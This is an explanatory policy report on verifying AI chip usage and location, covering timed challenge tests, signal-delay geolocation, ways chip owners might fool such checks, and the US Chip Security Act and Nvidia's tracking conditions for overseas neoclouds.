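An older proposal, in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), is meant to reveal the purpose of the work without counting operations. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) held in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about the training run to explain how it led to those weights. Governments would also monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

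In the check Ansari describes, the chip would hash each snapshot and either store the hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would pick a sample of chips, and the developer would supply the training records. The inspectors could then re-run a stretch of training from one saved point and see whether it arrives at the next. The method builds on work by Jia and colleagues, who showed that a developer can log weights during training as evidence of how a model was produced.

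The hash stops the developer from inventing a history afterwards. If the firmware saved one snapshot a day at a random moment, each of the example firm's chips would have 67 snapshots by the end of the run. A chip that had spent 30% of its time on an undeclared model would have about 20 that didn't fit the declared records, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of having none. Checking a fairly small sample of chips would therefore reveal a large hidden run.

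Verified records would also give the regulator P, the number of model parameters, and D, the number of training tokens, without relying on the firm's word. The architecture-based estimate would then be a real check on the hardware-based one.

This protects the firm's secrets less well, because somebody has to see the weights and the data. Shavit rejects zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else, because they take too much computing at this scale. He proposes that both sides run the check on a neutral cluster they trust, and he leaves a secure and efficient protocol for the records to future work. The snapshots depend on the firmware too, so an owner who defeated secure boot could save whatever weights it liked.

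### How long the meters would take

Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024, in a figure Ansari cites, that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On that estimate, a chip maker that started in December 2026 would reach that point between mid-2032 and late 2034.

Petrie and Aarne give a similar estimate for built-in hardware, 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs, then add the 2.7 to 3.9 years that an older generation stays useful for the most advanced training, according to a study by the research institute Epoch AI. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

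Firmware or add-on parts could be quicker to deploy. Petrie and Aarne think they could take 2 to 4 years if they fit easily into existing machines. The two propose a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million, whose projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work. They aimed to have FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks out of reach for built-in hardware.

There is little working hardware to judge from. Petrie and Aarne mention one FlexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power from outside at high resolution. They also say the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing software that uses existing trusted execution environments to sign a record of how a model was trained. Neither the prototype nor the software is a counter inside the chip. In April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working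 prototype.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to compromise on security and on which rules they can support. Barnett and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, rate on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness". Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. A firmware update could probably provide a meter good enough for a domestic regulator, and Ansari recommends starting there while developing sealed guarantee processors for treaties. A meter that a rival state would trust needs a better enclosure than anyone has demonstrated on a 1,200-watt chip.

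Waiting is also risky. Ansari points out that these mechanisms depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and that this concentration may end before the mechanisms are developed.

### Timed tests that trust neither the host nor the chip

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence that requires no new hardware. They assumed the worst case, in which the owner may have altered both the host and the chip's firmware, so a verifier can't trust any reading. The verifier can still give the chip a task and time the answer on the verifier's own clock. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should take longer.

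Researchers built four tests that do not need a meter the owner cannot alter, and ran them on two Nvidia data-centre chips, the H100 and the older, much smaller T4. They then repeated the tests while language models answered prompts on the same chip.

| Test | Part of the chip it occupies | Tested on | Effect of a language model on the same chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | General-purpose cores and memory | T4 | Slower answers, more so with a larger model |
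| Sequential delay | General-purpose cores | T4 | Slower answers, depending on how much the model used those cores |
| Matrix multiplication | Matrix units | H100 | Slower answers, more so with a larger model |
| Memory residency | Memory | H100 | A large delay once the model displaced the test data |

For the hash puzzle, the verifier sends a random number, and the chip has to find an input that, combined with it, gives a hash below a set target. Trial and error is the only way to do this. If the chip tries R inputs a second and each has a chance p of success, the average time to a solution is

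1 ÷ (R × p)

so a chip that has lost half its speed to another job takes twice as long on average. Luck makes individual times vary widely. The standard deviation of a single time equals the average, so the verifier needs many puzzles, and 300 of them reduce the random error to about 6%. With 300 puzzles on the T4, a small model using 2 gigabytes of memory slowed the answers moderately, and one using 9 gigabytes slowed them more.

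The sequential test uses a verifiable delay function. The chip repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed up a single chain, and a short proof lets the verifier confirm the answer quickly. The chip runs many chains at once to fill its cores. Run times were far more regular than those of the hash puzzles and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The test makes little use of the matrix units, though, so it can miss much of a language model's work.

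The third test covers that work. The chip multiplies two matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, which takes about 7 × 10^13 operations, or 0.07 seconds for an H100 at full speed. It repeats this with new matrices until a hash of data that includes the product falls below a target. The verifier can check a claimed product, A × B = C, without redoing the multiplication. It picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. A wrong answer passes one round at most half the time, so it passes five rounds at most once in 32. Five rounds take about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication, but the verifier has to allow for small rounding errors and needs the whole product, which is about a billion numbers.

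In the memory test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of the H100's fast memory with random data that can't be compressed. At a random moment within each two-minute period, it asks for a hash that depends on scattered parts of that data. The chip answers quickly if the data is still in its memory, but if the owner has moved the data to the host's memory to make room, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. Across 550 measurements the difference was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect even over a network. A model with 72 billion parameters was too big to fit beside the test data, so it displaced part of the data and caused the delay. Moving 60 gigabytes back takes about half a second even at the connection's full speed of 128 gigabytes a second, so a firm can't easily restore the data after the request arrives.

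### What the tests cost and how a firm could get around them

Monfared and colleagues measured the tests' effects over ten-minute periods while a language model ran continuously. The hash, delay and matrix tests run all the time, so they raised power use, took up memory and reduced the number of words the model produced. The memory test barely affected power or speed, but it occupied most of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving too little for a developer to train a large model. It therefore seems best suited to checking a claim that a chip is idle, and of little use for measuring a chip that a firm reports is in use.

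If the verifier sends puzzles only occasionally, a firm could cheat by briefly pausing training, answering at full speed and then resuming. It could also have another chip answer. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying the type of chip from tiny differences in how it rounds numbers, but this can't distinguish one H100 from another, and they acknowledge that an identical chip might do the work. A verifier could challenge every declared chip at once so that none is free to help another, but a firm with undeclared chips could use those.

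The researchers call the results "heuristic indicators", not proofs. A correct answer shows that somebody did the puzzle, and a slow one suggests that the chip was busy, but neither shows what the other job was or how many operations it took. The experiments show that the response times differ, but they don't set a threshold for deciding that a chip is busy. The researchers didn't calculate how often the tests would wrongly indicate that an idle chip was busy or a busy one idle. They leave it to later work to study whether the tests would still work if a firm adapted its behaviour. For the example claim, no one has shown that these tests could distinguish 35% utilisation from 30%, or even from 70%.

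*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues instead that purely cryptographic proofs still require far too much computation for AI, and that adequate security is hard to achieve without relying on the hardware. Monfared and colleagues don't really dispute this, since they present their tests as an addition to attestation. Their tests need less computation than such proofs because they prove much less.

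Another option is to collect evidence from the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes passive splitters on a data centre's optical fibres, which copy the traffic without interrupting it, and devices that record timestamped hashes of what enters and leaves. The verifier would use its own cluster to check declared work against those records. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips answering users would send out about 40 gigabytes a second. The proposal is still conceptual, but it uses existing parts and could be demonstrated with a single server or rack on each side.

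## Location checks by signal delay

Timing can also put an upper limit on how far away a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light. This is a sounder use of timing than the puzzles that test whether a chip is busy, which rely on a guess about what else the chip is doing. Later papers usually start from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

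### From a delay to a distance

The check is a single exchange of messages between the chip and a landmark, a trusted server at a known place.

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its attestation key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to the chip it asked for.

Only the landmark's clock matters, so an owner gains nothing by changing the time on the server.

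Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows the chip to be at most 100 km away:

d ≤ 100 × (t − s)

Here d is the distance in kilometres, t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, and s is the time the chip spends signing. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that signing probably takes under 1 millisecond. A verifier who doesn't know s can set it to zero, which makes the distance limit up to 100 km too large but never excludes the chip's true position. Subtracting too much would be worse, because a chip beyond the calculated limit could then pass.

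Suppose a buyer registers an H100 at a data centre in Singapore, with a landmark elsewhere in the city. The landmark might receive a reply 1.5 milliseconds after sending its challenge, which puts the chip within 150 km. If the chip is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the challenge and the reply each take at least 13 milliseconds, so the reply can't arrive in under about 26 milliseconds, however good the connection. A 5-millisecond limit would clear the Singapore chip and fail the Shenzhen one, with plenty of room for error.

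IAPS worked through a similar case using real delays between data centres, with a landmark in Osaka. The round trip to Tokyo took 9.33 milliseconds, so a chip with that delay must be within 933 km of Osaka. Tokyo is about 400 km away, but the 933 km circle still excludes China. It includes part of North Korea, though a chip there would be very unlikely to respond so quickly. The round trip to Shanghai took 48.48 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km. That circle includes most of China and all of Japan, so a delay that long couldn't show whether the chip was in Shanghai or in Tokyo on a bad connection.

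A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one reveals almost nothing about where it is. The check is still useful for export controls because the rule can require the owner to show that the chip is where it should be. If the chip doesn't reply in time, the owner has to explain why.

### Real routes and several landmarks

Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so its reply took more than three times the physical minimum. Internet traffic follows routes set by commercial agreements between networks, not the shortest path. In an IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500. IAPS also quotes round trips of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. A delay of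 356 milliseconds gives a limit of 35,600 km, which rules out no location, because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

A verifier can narrow the area where a chip could be in three ways. Congestion only adds delay, so the verifier can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply. It can also put landmarks inside data centres with direct fibre connections. Finally, it can have the landmarks time each other over known distances to learn how delay relates to distance in that region. This last method estimates the distance instead of setting a firm limit on it, so it is less reliable when the owner is dishonest.

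*AI Compute Governance* proposes correcting for congestion by having the verifier time an ordinary, unsigned ping to the place where the chip is supposed to be, then time the signed exchange. If the chip is there, the two times should differ only by the time needed for signing. A 3-millisecond ping and a 30-millisecond signed reply would suggest the signature came from somewhere else. But the owner also controls whatever answers the ordinary ping and could delay that reply to match, so the correction can only supplement a fixed time limit.

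With several landmarks, the chip must lie inside every circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining landmarks this way over the internet or satellite networks. An extra landmark helps only if its circle excludes part of the area where the others overlap. Suppose the Singapore landmark has placed a chip within 150 km, and a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, gets a reply in 5 milliseconds. The second circle has a radius of 500 km and contains the whole first circle, so it adds no information. A reply in 3.5 milliseconds would rule out the far side of the Singapore circle.

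The number of landmarks needed depends on what the location check must show. IAPS estimates that showing only that a chip is outside certain countries would take a few landmarks each in North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from the restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia might need one per major city. IAPS put the total at several dozen servers, each costing roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so the whole scheme would probably cost under $1 million for several years.

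A later estimate is much higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top of that range is small compared with the price of the chips.

### What accuracy to expect

Press coverage of Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds put location accuracy at "about 20 miles at best". Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) took the figure from Tech Times, which attributed it to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's study of the subject is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen.

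An accuracy of 20 miles (32 km) is demanding because light in fibre covers that distance and back in 0.32 milliseconds. All other delays in the reply (indirect cables, network equipment, signing) must therefore total less than 0.32 milliseconds, or the verifier must know their total to within that margin. The figure is a best case that requires a nearby landmark, a nearly direct line and a chip whose signing time hardly varies.

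Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a US bill on chip tracking, give less favorable figures. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, gives about 50 miles, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60. The best trial with wide coverage is *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which built a working location service and connected it to the Ethereum blockchain. The service covers the world, with a focus on the United States, and tolerates some dishonest participants. It located internet addresses rather than chips, so its results don't include the time a chip takes to sign its reply.

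| Reported accuracy | Same distance as round-trip delay | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Median error under 10 km | under 0.1 ms | A 2023 algorithm that IAPS cites, with excellent landmark coverage |
| About 32 km at best | 0.32 ms | CSET's figure, as Voltgrid News reports it |
| About 80 km | 0.8 ms | CAIS Action Fund |
| Median about 97 km | 0.97 ms | Foundation for American Innovation |
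| Within 100 km for "a large fraction of the area" | 1 ms | *BFT-PoLoc*, measured |
| Within 933 km | 9.33 ms | IAPS, plain limit from one landmark 400 km away |

These figures measure different things, so they don't really conflict. Any of them would be enough for the example above, since Singapore is 2,600 km from Shenzhen. The Foundation for American Innovation says that 60 miles gives nearly perfect accuracy about which country a chip is in, but that seems too strong near borders. IAPS notes that Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia. A chip in Kaliningrad could in principle answer a Gdansk landmark in 1 millisecond, so the landmark would have to require a faster reply, and a chip that really was in Gdansk might use up much of that time signing.

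No published trial on chips comes close to the BFT-PoLoc trial in scale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls the existing H100 demonstration "rudimentary". According to Transformer, that demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, an ordinary rental service, which suggests that a verifier could rent many of its landmarks instead of building them.

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional software update that could use a chip's confidential-computing features to indicate which country the chip was in. *Near-Term Verification Methods* adds that the update estimates location from signal delays to servers that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as combining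 such delays with telemetry from the server that houses the chip.

### Satellites, address lookups and inspectors

Satellite positioning is an alternative to delay checks, but its signals have trouble getting inside a data centre full of metal and radio interference, and the chip would need an antenna. It can be accurate to about 3 metres because the signals travel almost straight from satellite to receiver. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) notes that converting internet delays into distances is much less precise.

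The bigger problem is that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so a transmitter near the receiver can imitate them. University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course this way without its instruments detecting it. IAPS cites another team that did something similar with about $200 of equipment. A chip's owner could therefore use fake signals to make it report a false GPS position.

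An internet-address lookup compares the address a reply came from with registration records. It is cheap and needs no new hardware, but the owner can send the reply through a connection in any country. Checks based on nearby Wi-Fi networks or phone masts can be accurate to within 50 to 500 metres in cities, but they need an antenna, and their protocols have a long history of abuse. These methods are still useful as a cross-check on signal delay. If the delay is consistent with a chip in Singapore but the network path runs elsewhere, the verifier has a reason to investigate further.

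A CSET study assessed whether each method of checking a chip's location was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Video inspections, inspections by post, inventory software, satellite positioning and address lookups all failed on security. Only in-person visits and signal timing met all four criteria (Feldgoise, interviewed in Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspection did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any of them. But an inspector can also see which building a chip is in, open the server and follow up a suspicious reply, which timing can't do, and Feldgoise recommends keeping inspections for these tasks. Inspections are also the only choice for a data centre that stays off the internet.

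*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) raises the possibility of instead checking that many chips are together, without locating them. The verifier could set a puzzle too big for scattered chips to finish in the time allowed, or the chips could attest to one another. This would show whether a buyer had broken up a shipment and resold it, but a buyer who moved the whole cluster abroad would pass.

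### Cheating on the clock

The owner controls the network around the chip and can easily delay a reply. A delay makes the chip look farther away, never nearer, so under a fixed time limit it can only make the chip fail the check.

Added delay does more damage when the verifier estimates the chip's distance from each landmark than when it only calculates a maximum distance. Delaying the reply to one landmark but not another makes the chip appear farther from the first, which shifts its estimated position. IAPS cites 2010 work by Gill and colleagues in which added delays moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. With maximum-distance circles, extra delay enlarges some circles, but the chip's real position stays inside all of them.

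Making a reply faster is harder than delaying it. Researchers have sped up replies to ordinary pings, which anyone can answer, and *Secure Client and Server Geolocation* reports that combining faster and slower replies can make a machine appear within a few tens of kilometres of a false location the attacker chooses. The signed random number blocks the main trick, since a chip can't sign a number it hasn't received.

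A private line can be faster than the ordinary internet, so it can fool a verifier who has calibrated distance to typical internet delays, but not one who uses a limit based on the speed of light. Radio and laser links are faster again, because light in air travels at nearly its vacuum speed. A cautious verifier would therefore allow 150 km per millisecond of round trip instead of 100, which lowers the minimum for Shenzhen from 26 milliseconds to about 17. A 5-millisecond limit in Singapore would still work. Elsewhere, the larger circles would make it harder for honest chips to show that they were in a permitted place, and IAPS thinks, from experiments with real delays, that perhaps more than half would fail.

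The remaining way to fake a location is to have something other than the chip reply. One version works when the landmark times an ordinary ping and asks for the signature separately, because a server in Singapore can answer the ping while a chip in Shenzhen supplies the signature. To prevent this, the landmark has to time the signed reply itself. It is worth checking whether a given product does this, especially when its readings pass through software on the owner's server.

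A stolen key could also defeat the check, because a small computer at the declared site could use it to reply with the expected timing. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which an owner can't copy to another machine like a key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. To be useful, the method would have to work on thousands of chips of the same model. Petrie and colleagues instead propose protecting the key in a sealed enclosure.

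An attacker could also manipulate the landmarks. IAPS cites an experiment in which manipulating a third of them shifted a machine's apparent position by about 700 km. Landmarks close to a chip give the tightest bounds on its location, but those inside a hostile country would also be the easiest for its government to take over.

IAPS concludes that a capable and determined owner could probably evade the method, and compares it to a spam filter, which is worth having although it misses the better-written spam. The comparison is fair for smuggling, where catching some shipments raises the cost of the rest. A central register of chips would also help. Small errors in position are much easier to fake than large ones, so a smuggler would have to find chips registered near their real destination.

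### Whether it works at scale

Some critics think location verification would fail at global scale. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls it "Unreliable, Ineffective at Scale". In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, described tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not comment on his account. It has since made tracking a condition for its overseas neocloud customers, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

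A verifier that checked a million chips once a day would send only about 12 challenges a second, so message traffic is no obstacle. Most of the work is following up on failures. If 1% of those chips failed on a given day because of congestion or maintenance, someone would have to account for 10,000 chips. Repeating the challenge would clear most of them, and IAPS expects regulators to watch groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper, which cuts the number of cases further. A whole rack that stops responding is a much stronger reason to investigate than a single slow chip.

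Signal-delay checks can't locate chips that are switched off. *Near-Term Verification Methods* notes that a chip can't respond during shipping or storage, so the method doesn't work along the route where many diversions happen. A chip that never comes online looks the same whether it is in a warehouse in Singapore or running on an isolated network in China, and only an inspector can find out which.

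Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a problem that better timing wouldn't solve. An American cloud company might be using a GPU in Singapore to serve its customers, or a middleman linked to China might be using the same GPU to train models, and a location check would give the same result in both cases. Since customers use rented chips over the internet, a chip can be at its declared location and still be used by someone the export rules were meant to exclude.

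### What a confirmed location says about compute

If the firm claims 50,000 H100s at one named site, 50,000 signed replies within a tight time limit would show that those chips were near the site at the time of the check. This prevents some double counting, because the firm couldn't also list the same chips at a site on another continent. But the check is only accurate to 32 km. If half the chips were in another building across town, the check wouldn't detect it, and an inspector at the named address would find only the other half.

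IAPS suggests that regulators could also use location to spot large clusters of chips, then roughly estimate the size of model they could train. This would require locating chips to within a few kilometres, and so measuring the delay to within a few hundredths of a millisecond. Even then, the verifier would learn only how many chips were close together. Neither the timed reply nor the attestation it relies on contains any information about how much the chips have computed.

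## The Chip Security Act and other rules that require chip tracking

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for American AI chips sold abroad. Under the Chip Security Act, exporters of data-centre AI chips would need an approved way to verify that the chips have not gone to a country such as China. Congressional leaders plan to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of early December 2026, they had not published the final wording. In November, while they were negotiating, Nvidia made location checks compulsory for many of its cloud customers abroad, and the Commerce Department restricted how much computing foreign data centres can supply to Chinese firms.

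### From a bill to the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version a week later. In late summer 2025 Huizenga drafted an amendment to add the Act to that year's defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the Act did not become law.

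The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Huizenga's bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee had replaced the bill's original wording. Three months later, Huizenga proposed a further revision as an amendment to the House's new defence bill.

The House passed the defence bill in July, almost certainly without that amendment. Members could offer only the amendments that the House Rules Committee had selected. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists these, and Huizenga's only amendment on the list, No. 166, is about sharing missile technology with Australia and the United Kingdom. The list has no entry for No. 43, which leaves a small doubt.

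The Act got into the defence negotiations through the Senate instead. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the senators managing the defence bill put it in their package of changes in mid-July, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chip-making equipment. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China's government objected within days, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains.

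Senator Tim Scott chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for Cotton's bill. He first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the measures needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill.

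The Chip Security Act will probably become law within weeks, but both chambers still have to pass the final bill, and the Act's wording could change. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package.

### What the June text would require

Huizenga's June text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is the best guide to what the final version may contain. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for each covered chip and accepts several kinds:

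- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place where the buyer had approval to use the chips.
- Periodic attestations by a company with US headquarters, one of its subsidiaries, or another entity that the Secretary of Commerce judges reliable, confirming that no chips are missing.
- Signal-delay checks by a trusted landmark server.
- Any other mechanism that the Secretary decides can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a prohibited destination.

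An attestation in this list is a company's statement rather than evidence produced by a chip. To qualify, a US company has to keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The option seems to suit American cloud companies that run their own data centres abroad. They could comply by certifying that all their chips are present, without collecting any evidence from the hardware. This may be reasonable for catching smugglers, since a large cloud company has little reason to sell them its chips, but compute figures are hard to check because they rely on the same kind of self-reporting.

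The Secretary of Commerce can choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of diversion. For example, the Secretary might require signal-delay checks in Malaysia but accept a company's own report of where its chips are in Germany.

If the Act became law on 31 December 2026, the June timetable would run as follows:

1. By 29 July 2027 (210 days), Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose and how it will introduce them.
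2. By 27 September 2027 (270 days), it publishes draft regulations for comment.
3. By the end of 2027 (one year), it issues the final rule and begins to require the mechanisms.
4. By the end of 2028, and then every year until 2031, it assesses whether to add stronger mechanisms. It can require them up to two years after the assessment that recommended them.

The requirement covers chips designed or marketed for data centres, but not ordinary processors or the chips that route network traffic. The company that designs a chip could have duties under it, but a factory that only manufactures the chip would not. The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It therefore doesn't seem to apply to a chip already in a data centre in Singapore until that chip changes hands or crosses a border.

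The Secretary may also keep a register of covered chips, with the location and current end-user of each one. The Secretary could demand information for the register from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips. It resembles the chip registry that Ansari recommends, but would be optional and would exclude chips in the United States.

The Secretary can waive any of these requirements only after finding that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips free of the same requirements. Congress must also receive a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days in advance. A waiver would therefore be plausible if Huawei, the Chinese chip maker, began to win many overseas customers because its chips came without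 tracking, but an exporter's objection to the cost would not be enough on its own.

### How the wording softened

Some of the original requirements became options between May 2025 and June 2026, and others disappeared.

| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| What exporters need | Location verification on every covered chip | Any accepted mechanism, including audits and company attestations |
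| What it has to reveal | Whether the chip is at the location on its licence | Whether the chip has gone to a "destination of concern" |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report them | The final rule may require reports |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Study of what chips are computing | Included, as "workload verification methods" | Not mentioned |
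| Study of ways to modify smuggled chips | Included | Not mentioned, and the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch |
| Waiver | None | Available under three conditions |
| Register of chips | Optional, using information from licence holders | Optional, using information from the whole supply chain |

In the third row, a destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary adds. Under the 2025 bill, a licence holder who learned that a chip had moved from its approved site in Singapore to an unapproved one in Indonesia would have had to report it. The June text wouldn't require a mechanism that could detect the move unless the Secretary had added Indonesia.

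Showing that a chip is outside certain countries takes fewer landmark servers than confirming which city it is in. But a verifier of compute reports needs the city-level evidence, because it has to know which site each chip belongs to.

The March committee version had already replaced compulsory location verification with a choice of mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement, to verify "to the maximum extent practicable" whether a chip had been diverted. In June that phrase became "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's report to Congress, so a Secretary who recommended very little would only need to require very little. In July the administration had not yet taken a public position on the bill, so it is hard to guess how ambitious the report would be.

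The register is the exception, because the June text lets Commerce demand information from many more companies than the 2025 bill did.

### What the Act would leave out of a compute report

If the example firm's 50,000 H100s were in Ohio, a regulator would learn nothing new about them from the Act, because the June text does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States. American developers do much of their largest training domestically, and Californian officials would most want evidence about those runs.

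If the site were in Malaysia and the firm had imported its chips after the rule took effect, Commerce could have a record of how many H100s went to the firm and where they were. That record could give the regulator an outside estimate of the number of chips, which remote attestation can't provide. But Commerce would have to choose to keep the record, and the June text doesn't give the EU's AI Office or a Californian agency access to it.

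The Act also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to a chip for location verification. The checks would have to use software or firmware on existing designs, or in-person site visits. The Act therefore can't be relied on to provide new hardware that protects a location check, such as a sealed enclosure around the chip's signing key.

Strictly, the clause limits what the Act orders and does not forbid Commerce to act under other laws. The June text leaves the enforcement powers in those laws intact. The clause also concerns only location, so it wouldn't stop Commerce from studying tamper-resistant hardware for other purposes. Still, a company that received a demand for new circuits could cite the clause in its objection and expect some sympathy.

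The June text does not require anyone to measure chip use. The 2025 bill would have made Commerce examine workload verification, meaning ways to confirm what a chip is working on. Commerce could still do that under a general heading in the June text, which lets the Secretary assess any method that would prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation", but officials writing a rule against smuggling would have no particular reason to examine workloads.

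If the example firm reported 30% utilisation instead of 35%, its chips could comply with every part of the Act even though the report was false. The Act would help compute verification indirectly. Signal-delay checks need landmark servers, a list of enrolled chips and a procedure for following up on chips that don't respond. A verifier of compute reports would also need the list and the procedure, and extending a system that already worked would cost less than building a new one.

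### Nvidia's condition for overseas neoclouds

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Faisal's December article notes that the software can track processors for US government audits. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia gave no start date.

Nvidia also announced a compliance chief who will report to both chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Martin adds that the company is setting up a team for national security and global intelligence.

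Nvidia can enforce this rule without waiting for Congress by refusing to supply customers who don't comply. Its best chips are scarce, so it has more influence over neoclouds than most suppliers have over their customers. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, describes a report by The Information that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for a list of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates chips. It can also take chips back if the data centre meant for them falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment on the report and has not published these conditions.

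The customer lists may be more useful than the location checks for verifying a compute report. If a developer rented chips from four neoclouds and reported the compute from only one, Nvidia could in principle notice from the lists. However, the lists show planned capacity, and the neoclouds write them.

Fleet Intelligence also collects readings of how heavily each chip is used, which the Chip Security Act does not require. This commercial condition therefore comes closer to checking compute than the proposed law does. But operators can turn many of those readings off, and Nvidia's announcement was about smuggling, so there is no reason to assume that neoclouds will have to leave them on.

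The condition also leaves out many of the firms whose compute matters most. It does not cover neoclouds in the United States and, if "neocloud" has its usual meaning, it does not cover general cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft or developers that own their chips.

### Huang's testimony

Three days after the announcement, Huang testified at a televised Senate hearing that Scott chaired. According to Faisal, he acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. His admission makes the Act's compulsory check much easier to justify.

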